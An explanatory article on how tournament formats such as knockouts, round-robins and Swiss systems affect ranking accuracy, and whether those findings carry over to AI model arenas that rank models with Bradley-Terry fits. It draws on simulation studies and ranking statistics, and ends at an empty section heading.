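# Do the effects of tournament format on ranking reliability carry over to AI model arenas?

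## Tournaments, arenas and what makes a ranking reliable

A tournament is a series of matches used to rank the players. Its format, or schedule, determines who plays whom and how often. Statisticians began comparing formats around 1960, at first by calculating the best player's chance of winning and later by simulating whole tournaments on computers. They found that the format affects how closely the final ranking matches the players' true order of strength.

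AI models now compete in similar contests on platforms called arenas, which rank them from many head-to-head comparisons. In each comparison, or battle, two models respond to the same task, and a person, another model or the rules of a game determine which did better.

Tournaments and arenas share a problem described in *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022). Every player has a single strength that nobody can observe directly, and someone has to infer the order from results in which the stronger player usually wins but sometimes loses. A tournament has a list of entrants, a scheduling rule that the organiser fixes in advance, and a last match, whereas an arena continues indefinitely as new models arrive and old ones retire, so every ranking is provisional. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five additions to one company's text leaderboard between October 1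 and October 26, 2026.

Whether the findings about formats hold despite that difference matters to anyone who reads a leaderboard as final standings. Many people read these leaderboards. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described their site, now called Arena, as one of the most referenced leaderboards in the field, and leading AI developers cited it.

### Eight players, three formats

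In a knockout, a player who loses a match can no longer finish first. *Tournament design*, a research review by Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), gives the standard bracket for eight players, numbered from 1 (the strongest) to 8: 1 plays 8, 4 plays 5, 2 plays 7 and 3 plays 6. The winners of the first two matches meet in one semi-final, and the winners of the other two meet in the second. With four first-round matches, two semi-finals and a final, the bracket has seven matches. The total is always one less than the number of players, because each match eliminates one player until only the winner is left.

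Seeding arranges a bracket so that strong players meet late. It requires a prior estimate of the ranking that the tournament is supposed to find. Without one, the organiser draws the bracket at random.

An eight-player knockout takes seven matches and produces a winner and a runner-up, but it leaves two players tied for third and four tied for fifth. Sziklai and colleagues wanted a complete ranking, so in their version the losers keep playing one another for the lower places, which brings the total to 12 matches.

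In a round-robin, every player meets every other player equally often. Eight players form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so a single round-robin takes 28 matches and a double one takes 56. The number of matches grows quickly with the number of players. With 32 players, a single round-robin takes 496 matches, while a single-elimination knockout takes 31.

The Swiss system, which dates from a chess tournament in Zürich in 1895, has a fixed number of rounds, eliminates no one, and pairs players with similar scores. With eight players, three rounds take 12 matches. In the second round, winners play winners and losers play losers. In the third, each player again faces someone with the same number of wins. One player finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. Organisers commonly separate players on equal scores by the strength of their opponents. The Buchholz score, for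 instance, adds up the points that a player's opponents earned.

The organiser of a Swiss tournament sets the pairing rule before play begins but can't list all the pairings, because those in later rounds depend on earlier results. In this respect, the Swiss system is the closest of the three formats to an arena, whose operator uses a sampling rule to choose each new pair of models.

### From a vote to a leaderboard

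In a battle on Arena, a user enters a prompt and two anonymous models answer it. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes on the answers, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. A user who cannot decide can send follow-up questions to the same two models. After a vote, the site draws a new pair. When Chiang and colleagues described the interface in 2024, users could also vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad.

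According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Ordinary one-model chats are now a second source of votes. Arena began turning 10% of them into battles in March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May.

A new model appears on the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. On November 18, 2026 Arena's text leaderboard ran to more than 300 models. These were its first four rows, with the model names from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site:

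| Rank | Model | Score and margin | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The rank spread is the range of positions a model could hold given the margins of error on the scores. Claude Opus 5.5's score could be as high as 1513. The intervals of the two Gemini models start at 1516 and 1517, so both are clearly ahead of it. Muse Wonder's interval starts at 1505 and overlaps with Claude Opus 5.5's, so Muse Wonder isn't clearly ahead. Claude Opus 5.5's highest possible rank is therefore third.

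### What the scores mean

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player one strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Raw strengths of this kind are small numbers that few readers would find natural, so leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale, familiar from chess. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, and adds a constant. With R for a score on the new scale, the formula becomes

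P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A 400-point lead therefore gives ten-to-one odds of winning, or a probability of about 91%. A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, and a probability of 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64%. Sziklai and colleagues used the same formula to simulate tournaments of real chess players, football clubs and tennis players, so tournament research and arena research share their basic arithmetic.

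Predictions depend only on the difference between two models' scores, because the added constant cancels out. A score of 1526 therefore means nothing alone, and scores from separate leaderboards are not comparable. Differences at the top of an arena are small. Gemini 4 Carbon's four-point lead over its sibling corresponds to winning 50.6% of their battles. First and hundredth place on the November leaderboard were 87 points apart, which corresponds to a 62% win rate for the first-place model.

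The assumption that each player has a single strength is strong but useful. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, each step is worth 100 points, so A leads C by 200 points and should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never met. An arena can therefore rank 300 models without a large sample from each of their 44,850 pairs. The inference fails when results are non-transitive, meaning that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

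### Updating after each game, or fitting everything at once

The Elo scale is a unit of measurement. Elo updating is a procedure, and arenas have kept the first while abandoning the second. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physics professor, devised a rule that adjusts a rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the probability from the formula above. K caps how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

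Under this rule, the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and play twice, winning once each. If A wins first, the ratings move to 1516 and 1484. B's later win then counts as a mild upset, so B finishes ahead, at 1501.5 to 1498.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead, even though each has still won one game.

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, ranked models by Elo ratings. These ratings soon proved to depend on the order of the battles. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the site's battles in reverse shifted the ratings substantially. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, first tried to tune K, which controls how much each battle changes a rating, and then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random reorderings of the battles.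 In December 2023 it replaced the method, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains.

Since then the site has fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all results at once. The fit finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of wins and losses most probable. In the plain form of the fit, each AI model's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. The order of the games has no effect, and LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new scores hardly differed from the averages over reorderings, and the rankings were almost the same. The main improvement was in the margins of error, which the older method had made too wide. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the current leaderboards, still implements a Bradley-Terry fit.

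A single Bradley-Terry fit to all the games assumes that each model's strength stays fixed. Elo updating doesn't need this assumption because it gives recent games more weight than old ones. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that Elo scores adapt when conditions change but never converge, while the single fit converges to the true strengths if fixed true strengths exist.

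Most tournaments use neither procedure and just count wins or points. In a complete round-robin, this ranks the players in the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit would, because everyone has faced the same opponents. In a Swiss tournament the opponents differ, so two players with equal scores may have faced opponents of very different strength. An arena has the same problem on a larger scale, which is one reason it fits a statistical model.

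### Three things that people call reliability

A ranking method can be reliable in the sense that its average error is small. Tournament researchers call this efficacy: how closely a format's final ranking matches the true order of strength, on average over many repeats. Measuring it requires a way to count mistakes, and the usual unit is the inversion, a pair in which the weaker player stands above the stronger. Sziklai and colleagues illustrate it with five players whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

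| Ranking | Order, from first to last | Inversions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 6 | −0.2 |

Five players form ten pairs. Ranking C puts six of these pairs in the wrong order: 3 above 1 and 2, 5 above 1, 2 and 4, and 4 above 2. Kendall's tau turns this count into a measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ranking A scores (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, and C scores (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and randomly shuffled rankings score 0 on average. Studies of Swiss chess tournaments use measures of this kind to assess ranking quality, including Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner's *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021)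 and *The Swiss Gambit* (2023).

All of this requires a true order to compare rankings with. Researchers who simulate a tournament set that order in advance, but those who study an arena have to define what it means. Chiang and colleagues defined a model's true score as its Bradley-Terry strength in the whole population of votes from which their data came, with every pair of models equally likely to meet. Under that definition, the true order depends on who votes and what they ask.

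Reliability can also mean that repeating the same contest gives a similar outcome. Ranking variance is how much the final ranking, or its error, changes between repeats. It is separate from average error, since listing the players alphabetically gives the same ranking every time but is usually badly wrong. The ranking can also change while its error stays the same. If the only mistake in one run is to swap the top two players, and the only mistake in the next is to swap the bottom two, both rankings have an error of one inversion even though they differ at both ends.

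Sziklai and colleagues found that extra matches make results "more accurate but somewhat less precise", measuring precision by the spread of the inversion count as a share of its average. This relative spread can rise even when the absolute spread shrinks. For example, if the average fell from 100 inversions to 50 and the spread from 15 to 10, the relative spread would rise from 15% to 20%.

An arena runs only once, so its operator has to estimate this variation from the votes it has. For a long time Arena did this by repeatedly resampling its data and recomputing the scores. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly identical margins of error. These margins cover chance variation among votes of the same kind, but not a bias that affects all of them. When Arena began to place battles inside existing chats, it found that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation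 as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for this when fitting the scores, because otherwise more votes would have narrowed the margins around the wrong scores.

Many readers care about whether the method puts the best player first, which Devriesere and colleagues call effectivity or predictive power. Rankings A and B have the same tau, but only B has the right winner. Sziklai and colleagues therefore also computed a weighted count that gives mistakes near the top more weight: about 1.44 for A, 0.62 for B and 4.61 for C. Knockouts sometimes do well at putting the best player first but poorly on the full order. Arena's November leaderboard had the opposite weakness, since its margins showed that both Gemini 4 models ranked above Claude Opus 5.5 but not which model was the best.

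## What simulations of tournament formats found

Statisticians can calculate exact results for small tournaments, but the number of possible outcomes soon becomes unmanageable. An eight-player round-robin has 28 matches, which gives 2^28 possible sets of results, about 268 million. With 32 players, the number has 150 digits. Researchers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. They give imaginary players known strengths, simulate the tournament many times by drawing each match result at random with odds that depend on those strengths, and compare each final ranking with the true order.

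Sziklai and colleagues used this method to find which format makes the best use of a limited number of matches. They say no earlier researchers had framed the question this way, and a comparison that ignores the number of matches will usually favour the longest format.

### Thirty-two players and nine formats

They simulated nine formats with 32 players each. A Swiss tournament of that size has 16 matches per round, so for most of the other formats there is a Swiss tournament of the same length:

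| Format | Matches | Swiss rounds with as many matches |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout with placement matches | 80 | 5 |
| Eight groups of four, then knockouts | 112 | 7 |
| Draw and process | 160 | 10 |
| Four groups of eight, then knockouts | 176 | 11 |
| Two rounds of groups, then knockouts | 208 | 13 |
| Best-of-three knockout | 240 | 15 |
| Round-robin | 496 | 31 |
| Double round-robin | 992 | none |

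In the knockout, first-round losers compete for places 17 to 32, second-round losers for places 9 to 16, and so on, until everyone has played five matches. Draw and process, a format from croquet, consists of two knockouts with the same players. The organiser arranges the second bracket so that players who could have met early in the first can meet only near the end of the second, then merges the two sets of results. A 31-round Swiss tournament is a round-robin, since everyone meets everyone else.

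For each round of the Swiss tournament, Sziklai and colleagues gave a weight to each pair of players who had not yet met. They calculated it by adding one to each player's score and multiplying the two numbers. A program then chose the set of pairs with the largest total weight. Suppose two players have three wins and two have one. Pairing players with equal scores gives 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20, and pairing players with different scores gives 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16, so the program pairs players with equal scores as far as earlier meetings allow. The player with the most wins finishes first, and Buchholz scores break ties.

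The winning probabilities came in six sets. Three of them were artificial and followed the formula

P(A beats B) = 0.5 + skill × (rank of B − rank of A) / 100.

With skill set to 1, the best player beats the second-best 51% of the time and the weakest 81% of the time. With skill at 5, a player beats the next one down 55% of the time and always beats anyone ten or more places lower. With skill at 10, a player beats the next one down 60% of the time and always beats anyone five or more places lower.

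The other three sets came from the Elo ratings of real competitors: chess players at the 2017 World Cup, football clubs in the 2017/18 Champions League and tennis players at the 2017 Monte Carlo Masters. These sets are the closest to an arena because they use the Elo formula, under which an upset is always possible. If each player beat the next one down 60% of the time, the formula would give a player an 88% chance of beating someone five places lower, compared with 100% in the steepest artificial field.

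Sziklai and colleagues ran a million simulations for each set. To check that this was enough, they compared the averages of ten blocks of runs and concluded that each reported average was within 0.5% of its true value. They left out draws and home advantage. Leaving out draws makes single chess results noisier than they really are, because strong players draw many of their games.

### Where extra matches help

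The round-robins produced the most accurate rankings, as expected given their length. Playing the round-robin twice reduced inversions by about 15% in chess, about 25% in football, tennis and the flattest artificial field, and 40% in the steepest artificial field.

The best-of-three knockout gained much less from its additional matches. It has three times as many matches as the ordinary knockout, but it reduced inversions by less than 8% in all six fields. Draw and process did better with 160 matches than the best-of-three knockout did with 240. A best-of-three series favours the stronger player only slightly more than a single match does, since a player who wins 64% of single matches wins 70% of such series. A second bracket instead matches players with new opponents, each of whom adds information about where a player belongs in the field.

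The five-round Swiss tournament and the knockout make the cleanest comparison, because both have 80 matches and every player plays five of them. Sziklai and colleagues estimated how often the Swiss ranking would contain fewer inversions:

| Field | Chance that the Swiss ranking has fewer inversions |
|---|---|
| Chess | 0.560 |
| Artificial, skill 1 | 0.635 |
| Football | 0.668 |
| Tennis | 0.710 |
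| Artificial, skill 5 | 0.904 |
| Artificial, skill 10 | 0.938 |

A value of 0.5 would mean the choice of format made no difference. A chess organiser who switched from knockout to Swiss would therefore get a better ranking only slightly more than half the time. In the steepest field, the switch would almost certainly improve the ranking.

The formats differ most in what happens after an early defeat. A player who loses in the first round of the knockout can finish no higher than 17th, even if the draw paired the two strongest players. In a five-round Swiss tournament, that player can win the other four matches and finish in the top six. In a steep field, a strong player who loses early nearly always recovers this way. In a flat field, the later matches are also close to coin tosses, so luck strongly affects the rankings in both formats.

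Single battles in an arena resemble matches in the flat fields, since the first-place model on Arena's November leaderboard beat the hundredth only 62% of the time. But an arena collects thousands of votes per model, while the simulated players had only five matches each, so neither end of the table reliably shows how large the effect would be in an arena.

The Swiss system also ranked the field more accurately than every group format of the same length. Among the three real fields, its lead was largest in tennis and smallest in chess.

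### Finding the winner

Most of this advantage disappeared when only first place counted. The winner of a Swiss tournament was on average about as strong as the winner of a knockout or of draw and process. In the steepest field, adding matches did not consistently help to pick the best player, and the round-robin was surprisingly poor at it.

The formula for that field may explain why. The best player loses to the players ranked second to fifth with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and always beats everyone ranked lower. Over a full round-robin, the best player therefore averages one defeat and the second-best averages 1.6. Each plays 31 matches, but only a few have uncertain results, so one upset can reverse their order. In a knockout, some of the four players who could beat the best player eliminate each other before the best player has to meet them.

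A Japanese study, *Evaluation of Pairing Systems on Swiss-system Tournament by Simulation*, found a similar reversal within the Swiss system. It simulated many combinations of player numbers, round numbers and distributions of strength, and in some of them extra rounds made a correct result less likely. Adding matches is therefore a good way to improve the whole ranking, but a less dependable way to get the top place right.

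### Average error and its spread

An organiser runs a tournament only once, so the spread around these averages also matters. When Sziklai and colleagues plotted 100,000 runs of the knockout and the five-round Swiss tournament at skill 5, the inversion counts closely followed a bell curve. Assuming that shape and equal standard deviations for both formats, a probability of 0.560 means that their averages are about 0.2 standard deviations apart, and a probability of 0.938 means that they are about 2.2 apart. In the chess field, where the gap is about 0.2, luck therefore affects the error of a single ranking far more than the choice between these two formats does.

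The spread of the inversion count relative to its mean differed little between formats and rose with extra matches, though Sziklai and colleagues call the increase slight. In the steepest field, this relative spread reached almost 30% for the double round-robin, and the second round-robin removed 40% of the inversions. With that many fewer inversions, the relative spread would have had to rise by two-thirds, for example from 18% to 30%, to keep the absolute spread unchanged. Since the increase was slight, the absolute spread must have fallen.

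### What seeding adds

All of these results come from random draws. How much seeding helps depends on how accurate the estimated order of the players is. Sziklai and colleagues first seeded the players by their true order, which improved accuracy by up to 10%. The format with eight groups gained the most. The draw and process format became less accurate, probably because its second bracket depends on the first, and seeding the first left poor pairings for the second.

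No organiser has a perfect estimate of players' strengths, so Sziklai and colleagues built a realistic one from chess data. For six large tournaments between 2017 and 2019, they compared 900 pre-event ratings with performance ratings, which express a player's results in one event on the Elo scale. About one player in nine performed more than 100 points above their rating, and about as many performed more than 100 points below it. In each simulated tournament, the researchers added random differences of this kind to the ratings to create the true strengths, but seeded the players by the original ratings. The gain from seeding fell to 3% at most. The unseeded Swiss system remained more accurate than any seeded format.

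The 3% is probably too low. A performance rating here covers only nine to eleven games, so it depends heavily on luck. For a player who faces ten equal opponents and draws half of the games, chance alone gives the performance rating a standard deviation of nearly 80 points. The differences in the chess data have about the same standard deviation. Sziklai and colleagues treated all of that scatter as error in the ratings, so their simulated organisers knew less about the players than real ones do. The benefit of good seeding plausibly lies between the two figures, which would still make it a minor influence on accuracy.

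The Japanese study also found that seeding entrants by strength could make the results worse in the Swiss system, where seeding mainly affects the first round.

### Why earlier studies rated the Swiss system lower

Devriesere and colleagues note that two earlier studies, Appleton's *May the best man win?* (1995) and one by Dinh and colleagues (2020), had found the Swiss system "rather weak in identifying the true ranking of players". Neither conflicts with the results of Sziklai and colleagues as much as that description suggests.

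Appleton studied how often the best entrant wins, and did not assess the rest of the ranking. For closely matched players, the double round-robin was the most effective format if there was time for it. When there was time for relatively few games, seeded draw and process was a strong contender. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) reports that Appleton's Swiss tournaments had 8 or 16 players and five rounds. With 16 players, five rounds take 40 matches, while a double round-robin takes 240. This difference in length explains much of the double round-robin's lead.

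Draw and process succeeds because the question is who the best player is, and in a knockout without placement matches, every match is between players who can still win. Its length does not explain the result, since two ordinary 16-player knockouts have only 30 matches between them. The same point qualifies the comparison at 80 matches. A 32-player knockout finds its winner in 31 matches, and the other 49 in the version by Sziklai and colleagues only sort out lower places. A Swiss tournament with 32 matches has only two rounds and leaves eight players unbeaten. An organiser who needs only a champion can therefore get one from a knockout in far fewer matches.

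Ties can also make the Swiss system look worse. With 16 players and no drawn games, one player is unbeaten after four rounds. If that player loses in the fifth, three or four players finish with four wins. Csató and Sziklai report that Appleton counted the best player's victories in three ways: with random tie-breaking, as sole winner, and as sole or joint winner. If the best player were among those tied, random tie-breaking would credit them with only a third or a quarter of a victory on average, and counting sole winners would credit them with none. Sziklai and colleagues separated tied players by the strength of their opponents, which uses some of the information that random tie-breaking ignores. With 32 players, they found that draw and process was not generally better than the Swiss system even at finding the winner.

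Dinh and colleagues instead treated a tournament as a procedure for sorting eight players, in which the stronger player always wins. *Reaper Tournament System* (Bao, Xiong and Iida, 2018), an earlier study with the same method and some of the same authors, tested all 40,320 ways of placing the eight players in the draw. A three-round Swiss tournament always ranked the best and worst players correctly, but it ranked each of the six players in between correctly only 33% to 62% of the time. A round-robin got the entire order right every time.

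The Swiss tournament's 12 matches, with two possible results each, can produce 2^12 = 4,096 different records. Eight players can be ranked in 40,320 orders, so no schedule of 12 matches could have ranked them all correctly every time. The test also excluded upsets, so formats that let players recover from an unlucky defeat gained no advantage. In Devriesere and colleagues' summary table, the single knockout is the worst format in both Appleton's study and that of Dinh and colleagues.

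Other evidence agrees with Sziklai and colleagues. *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* cites work by Elmenreich and colleagues (2009), who compared sorting methods by how closely their output resembled the true order. The three best were a round-robin, a method modelled on the Swiss system, and merge sort, a standard computer algorithm that repeatedly merges sorted lists. Almost every study uses its own model of winning probabilities, and Devriesere and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a format from that of the model. The ordering of formats found by Sziklai and colleagues is more persuasive than most because it held, with exceptions for first place, in six quite different fields.

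### The rule that turns results into ranks

Adding many matches to a tournament can make the strongest team less likely to win. In the Extraliga, the top Czech ice hockey league, 14 teams each play 52 round-robin matches, and the best ten then enter playoffs for the title. Lahvička (2015), in *The Impact of Playoffs on Seasonal Uncertainty in the Czech Ice Hockey Extraliga*, estimated that the playoffs lower the strongest team's average chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%.

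*Impact of playoffs on seasonal uncertainty in Czech ice hockey Extraliga* (Lahvička, 2013), the working-paper version, describes the simulation. Lahvička used the actual scores from six seasons to estimate each team's strength in attack and defence, at home and away, then simulated each season a million times, generating a score for every match. The model included the goals that teams score and concede when they replace the goaltender with an extra attacker near the end of a match.

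Several features of these playoffs should help the best team. From the quarter-finals onwards, each round is a best-of-seven series, the highest remaining seed always meets the lowest, and the higher-ranked team plays any deciding match at home. Even so, a team that wins 60% of its matches against every opponent has a 71% chance of winning one best-of-seven series and only a 36% chance of winning three such series in a row. The 52 regular-season matches determine who qualifies and who plays whom, but after that their results no longer count. Lahvička's result therefore shows the effect of discarding those results as much as the weakness of knockouts. According to Devriesere and colleagues, the drop is larger when the strongest team is more dominant, and it persists if team strengths vary or teams behave strategically.

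Csató and Sziklai examined the same issue within the Swiss system by simulating chess tournaments for teams of four. Unlike the 2022 study, they allowed draws. In the more realistic of two settings, 32 teams played between 3 and 12 rounds, and each team was 10 Elo points stronger than the next. Csató and Sziklai ran 40,000 simulations per tournament and compared ways of scoring a match. Board points add up the results of the four individual games. Match points depend only on the team's overall result, so a 4–0 win is worth the same as a 2.5–1.5 win. The Chess Olympiad switched from board points to match points in 2008.

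More rounds made the rankings more accurate, with diminishing returns, but also made it more likely that one team would secure first place before the last round. The chance of this stayed below 3% even after 12 rounds with board points, but exceeded 6% after only seven with match points. Board points gave the best available combinations of accuracy and suspense throughout, and the sum of board points and match points gave better combinations than match points alone. In a second setting, with one strong team and 15 weaker teams of equal strength, raising the strong team's chance of winning from 67% to 71% increased the risk of first place being secured early from 3.3% to more than 5.6%.

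The comparison of scoring rules is relevant to arenas, even though suspense matters little there. The trade-off changed with how the organisers counted results, although the format and the teams stayed the same.

### The case for carrying these results over to arenas

The simulations suggest that matches against varied opponents help more than repeat matches against the same one, and that pairing players with similar records gives a more accurate full ranking for the same number of matches. An arena's operator could therefore, it seems, reduce ranking error by choosing a model's opponents in the same way. That conclusion depends on five premises, most of which the researchers built into their simulations.

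1. Each player has one strength, and the strengths put all players in a single order. Sziklai and colleagues made this a condition of every set of winning probabilities. If A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. With non-transitive results, no single order could describe who tends to beat whom, and an inversion would no longer have a clear meaning.

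2. Strengths stay fixed during the event. Sziklai and colleagues assumed that all players perform at their best in every match. This is a reasonable simplification for a chess tournament that ends within a couple of weeks, but an arena's results accumulate for as long as the operator keeps counting them.

3. A known rule sets the opponents. In every simulated format, a draw, a fixed schedule or the results so far determined who played whom. No player could choose opponents or turn down a match, and the organiser had no reason to give some players more attention than others.

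4. All players have the same number of matches, the matches are independent of each other, and each player enters once. Sziklai and colleagues added placement matches to the knockout partly to equalise the numbers, and they left unequal schedules for later research. On Arena's November leaderboard, the second-placed model had almost five times as many votes as the first.

5. The same method turns results into ranks. The tournament studies themselves only partly meet this condition. Sziklai and colleagues ranked knockout players by the round in which they lost and Swiss players by their number of wins, so some of the measured difference between formats may come from the ranking rules. The choice of rule matters most when players have faced different opponents. Csató, Devriesere and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking matters*, applied several ranking methods to the new league phase of football's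 Champions League, in which 36 teams each play only some of the others, and doubted that the official points table gave the best ranking. An arena that adopted Swiss pairings would still rank its models with a Bradley-Terry fit, and the simulations leave open how much of the Swiss system's advantage would remain.

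## Why the schedule changes the error

A tournament format involves two separate decisions, who plays whom and how to rank the players from the results. Csató and Sziklai treat pairing and ranking as the two main design problems of the Swiss system. An arena would borrow only the pairing, so its operator needs to know how much of a format's error comes from the pairing and how much from the ranking rule.

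### Similar matches, different ranking rules

The comparison between the knockout and the Swiss system at 80 matches is largely a comparison of ranking rules, because both formats pair players with similar records. The knockout with placement matches pairs players who have won and lost in the same rounds, while the Swiss system only requires opponents to have about the same number of wins.

The knockout and Swiss formats differ much more in their rankings than in their matches. In the knockout that Sziklai and colleagues simulated, a player who wins the first match and loses the next four finishes one place above a player who loses the first and wins the next four. The Swiss system ranks players by wins, so the player with four would finish far above the player with one.

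Elimination therefore heavily penalises a hard first-round draw. A Bradley-Terry fit ignores the order of the rounds, and a loss to a strong opponent lowers a player's estimated strength less than a loss to a weak one. If the organisers of both tournaments ranked players this way, part of the Swiss system's advantage would disappear, though the simulations do not show how much.

The same distinction helps explain why the best-of-three knockout gained so little from three times as many matches. Its players always played the third match, even after one had won the first two. But the bracket used only the winner of each series, so a 3–0 result counted the same as 2–1, whereas a fit to the match results would have used the difference.

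Ranking rules also matter in real competitions. Csató and colleagues re-ranked the 2024/25 Champions League league phase and found that reasonable alternatives to the points table would have changed which teams went directly to the round of 16 and which were eliminated.

### One Swiss table ranked three ways

Suppose eight players play a four-round Swiss tournament, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. The Buchholz column gives the total points scored by each player's opponents. The last column gives each player's strength from a Bradley-Terry fit that counts a draw as half a win for each side. Strengths are in Elo points above or below the average player.

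| Player | Beat | Drew with | Lost to | Points | Buchholz | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, F, G | B | – | 3.5 | 7 | +360 |
| B | G, H | A | D | 2.5 | 7.5 | +127 |
| C | D, F | E | G | 2.5 | 6.5 | +33 |
| D | B, E | – | A, C | 2 | 10.5 | +110 |
| E | H | C, F | D | 2 | 7 | −57 |
| F | H | E | A, C | 1.5 | 9 | −111 |
| G | C | – | A, B, H | 1 | 9.5 | −193 |
| H | G | – | B, E, F | 1 | 7 | −269 |

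On points alone, B ties with C, D with E, and G with H. The Buchholz scores break all three ties and produce the order in the table. The fit gives the same order except that it ranks D above C, although C scored half a point more and beat D.

D ranks below C because it faced stronger opponents. D's four opponents have an average fitted strength of +116, compared with −63 for C's. Buchholz scores also reflect this difference, but organisers use them only to separate players with equal points, so trailing by half a point is enough to keep D below C.

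*On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (Csató, 2015) describes it as a known defect of the Swiss system that ranking by points favours players who start badly and improve. For example, D won the first two matches and then had to play other successful players, while C lost in the first round and then met weaker opponents. Csató notes that players sometimes aim for an early draw or defeat.

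Csató's remedy is a least-squares fit, which finds the strengths whose differences most closely match the results. Like a Bradley-Terry fit, it takes account of a player's opponents, their opponents, and so on. He tried it on the European Team Chess Championships of 2011 and 2013 and recommended it partly because it agreed well with the results already played and its ranking changed little from round to round. Agreement with those results is weak evidence, since the fit is designed to match them. Stability is little evidence of accuracy, because a stable ranking can still be wrong.

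### How much one match reveals

Even an ideal ranking rule is limited by the information the matches produce. The amount of information depends first on how evenly matched the players are.

Suppose A beats B with probability p, and they play n matches. A's observed win rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. To convert an error in the win rate into an error in the strength difference, divide by the slope of the curve that links the two. In the Bradley-Terry model, this slope is also p(1 − p). Since variances scale with the square, the variance of the estimated difference is approximately

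[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1 / [n × p(1 − p)].

Each match therefore contributes p(1 − p), its Fisher information. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* sums the same quantity over all comparisons to get the information in a whole arena.

| Elo gap | Favourite's chance of winning | Information per match | Matches worth 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
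| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

Results between equal players are the hardest to predict, but they also respond most to a small change in strength. When the favourite wins 99% of the time, even a large change in strength barely affects the win rate.

This is the usual argument for pairing players of similar strength. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) applies it to a way of marking in which judges compare pieces of work two at a time. Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of that approach, claimed that pairing work of similar quality took fewer judgements than random pairing to produce equally reliable marks. The paper counts Swiss scheduling among the methods that pair work this way.

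In the tournament simulations, 378 of the 496 round-robin matches in the artificial field with the largest gaps in strength had certain results, so they could establish only the rough order. But closer pairings would add little at the top of an arena, because a battle between first and hundredth place on Arena's November leaderboard provides 94% as much information as one between equally strong models.

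### Matches as wires

Most of what an organiser learns about two players comes from their matches against others. If A has played B and B has played C, the estimated gap between A and C is the sum of the two estimated gaps. The errors in those two estimates are independent, so their variances also add.

When several independent routes connect A to C, the best estimate is an average of the routes' estimates, each weighted by its precision (1 divided by its variance). The precision of that average is the sum of the routes' precisions.

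Electrical resistance follows the same two rules. The resistances of resistors in a line add up, and so do the conductances (1 divided by resistance) of resistors side by side. The comparison graph can therefore be treated as a circuit in which every match is a wire with a resistance of one ohm. Four matches between the same players are four parallel wires, which together have a resistance of a quarter of an ohm. The effective resistance between two players is what a meter would show with one probe on each. It is low when many short, separate routes connect them.

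For nearly equal players, each match carries information of 0.25, so

variance of the estimated strength difference ≈ 4 × effective resistance.

For unequal players, each match gets a conductance of p(1 − p), and the resistance of the resulting circuit equals the variance. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved that the errors approach a bell curve with this variance as the number of players grows, if the graph is well enough connected.

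No ranking rule can eliminate this part of the format's effect on error. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) studies schedules in which each linked pair plays many matches. It proves that every method of estimating strengths has a worst-case error at least proportional to the square root of the average resistance.

### Eight players and 28 matches

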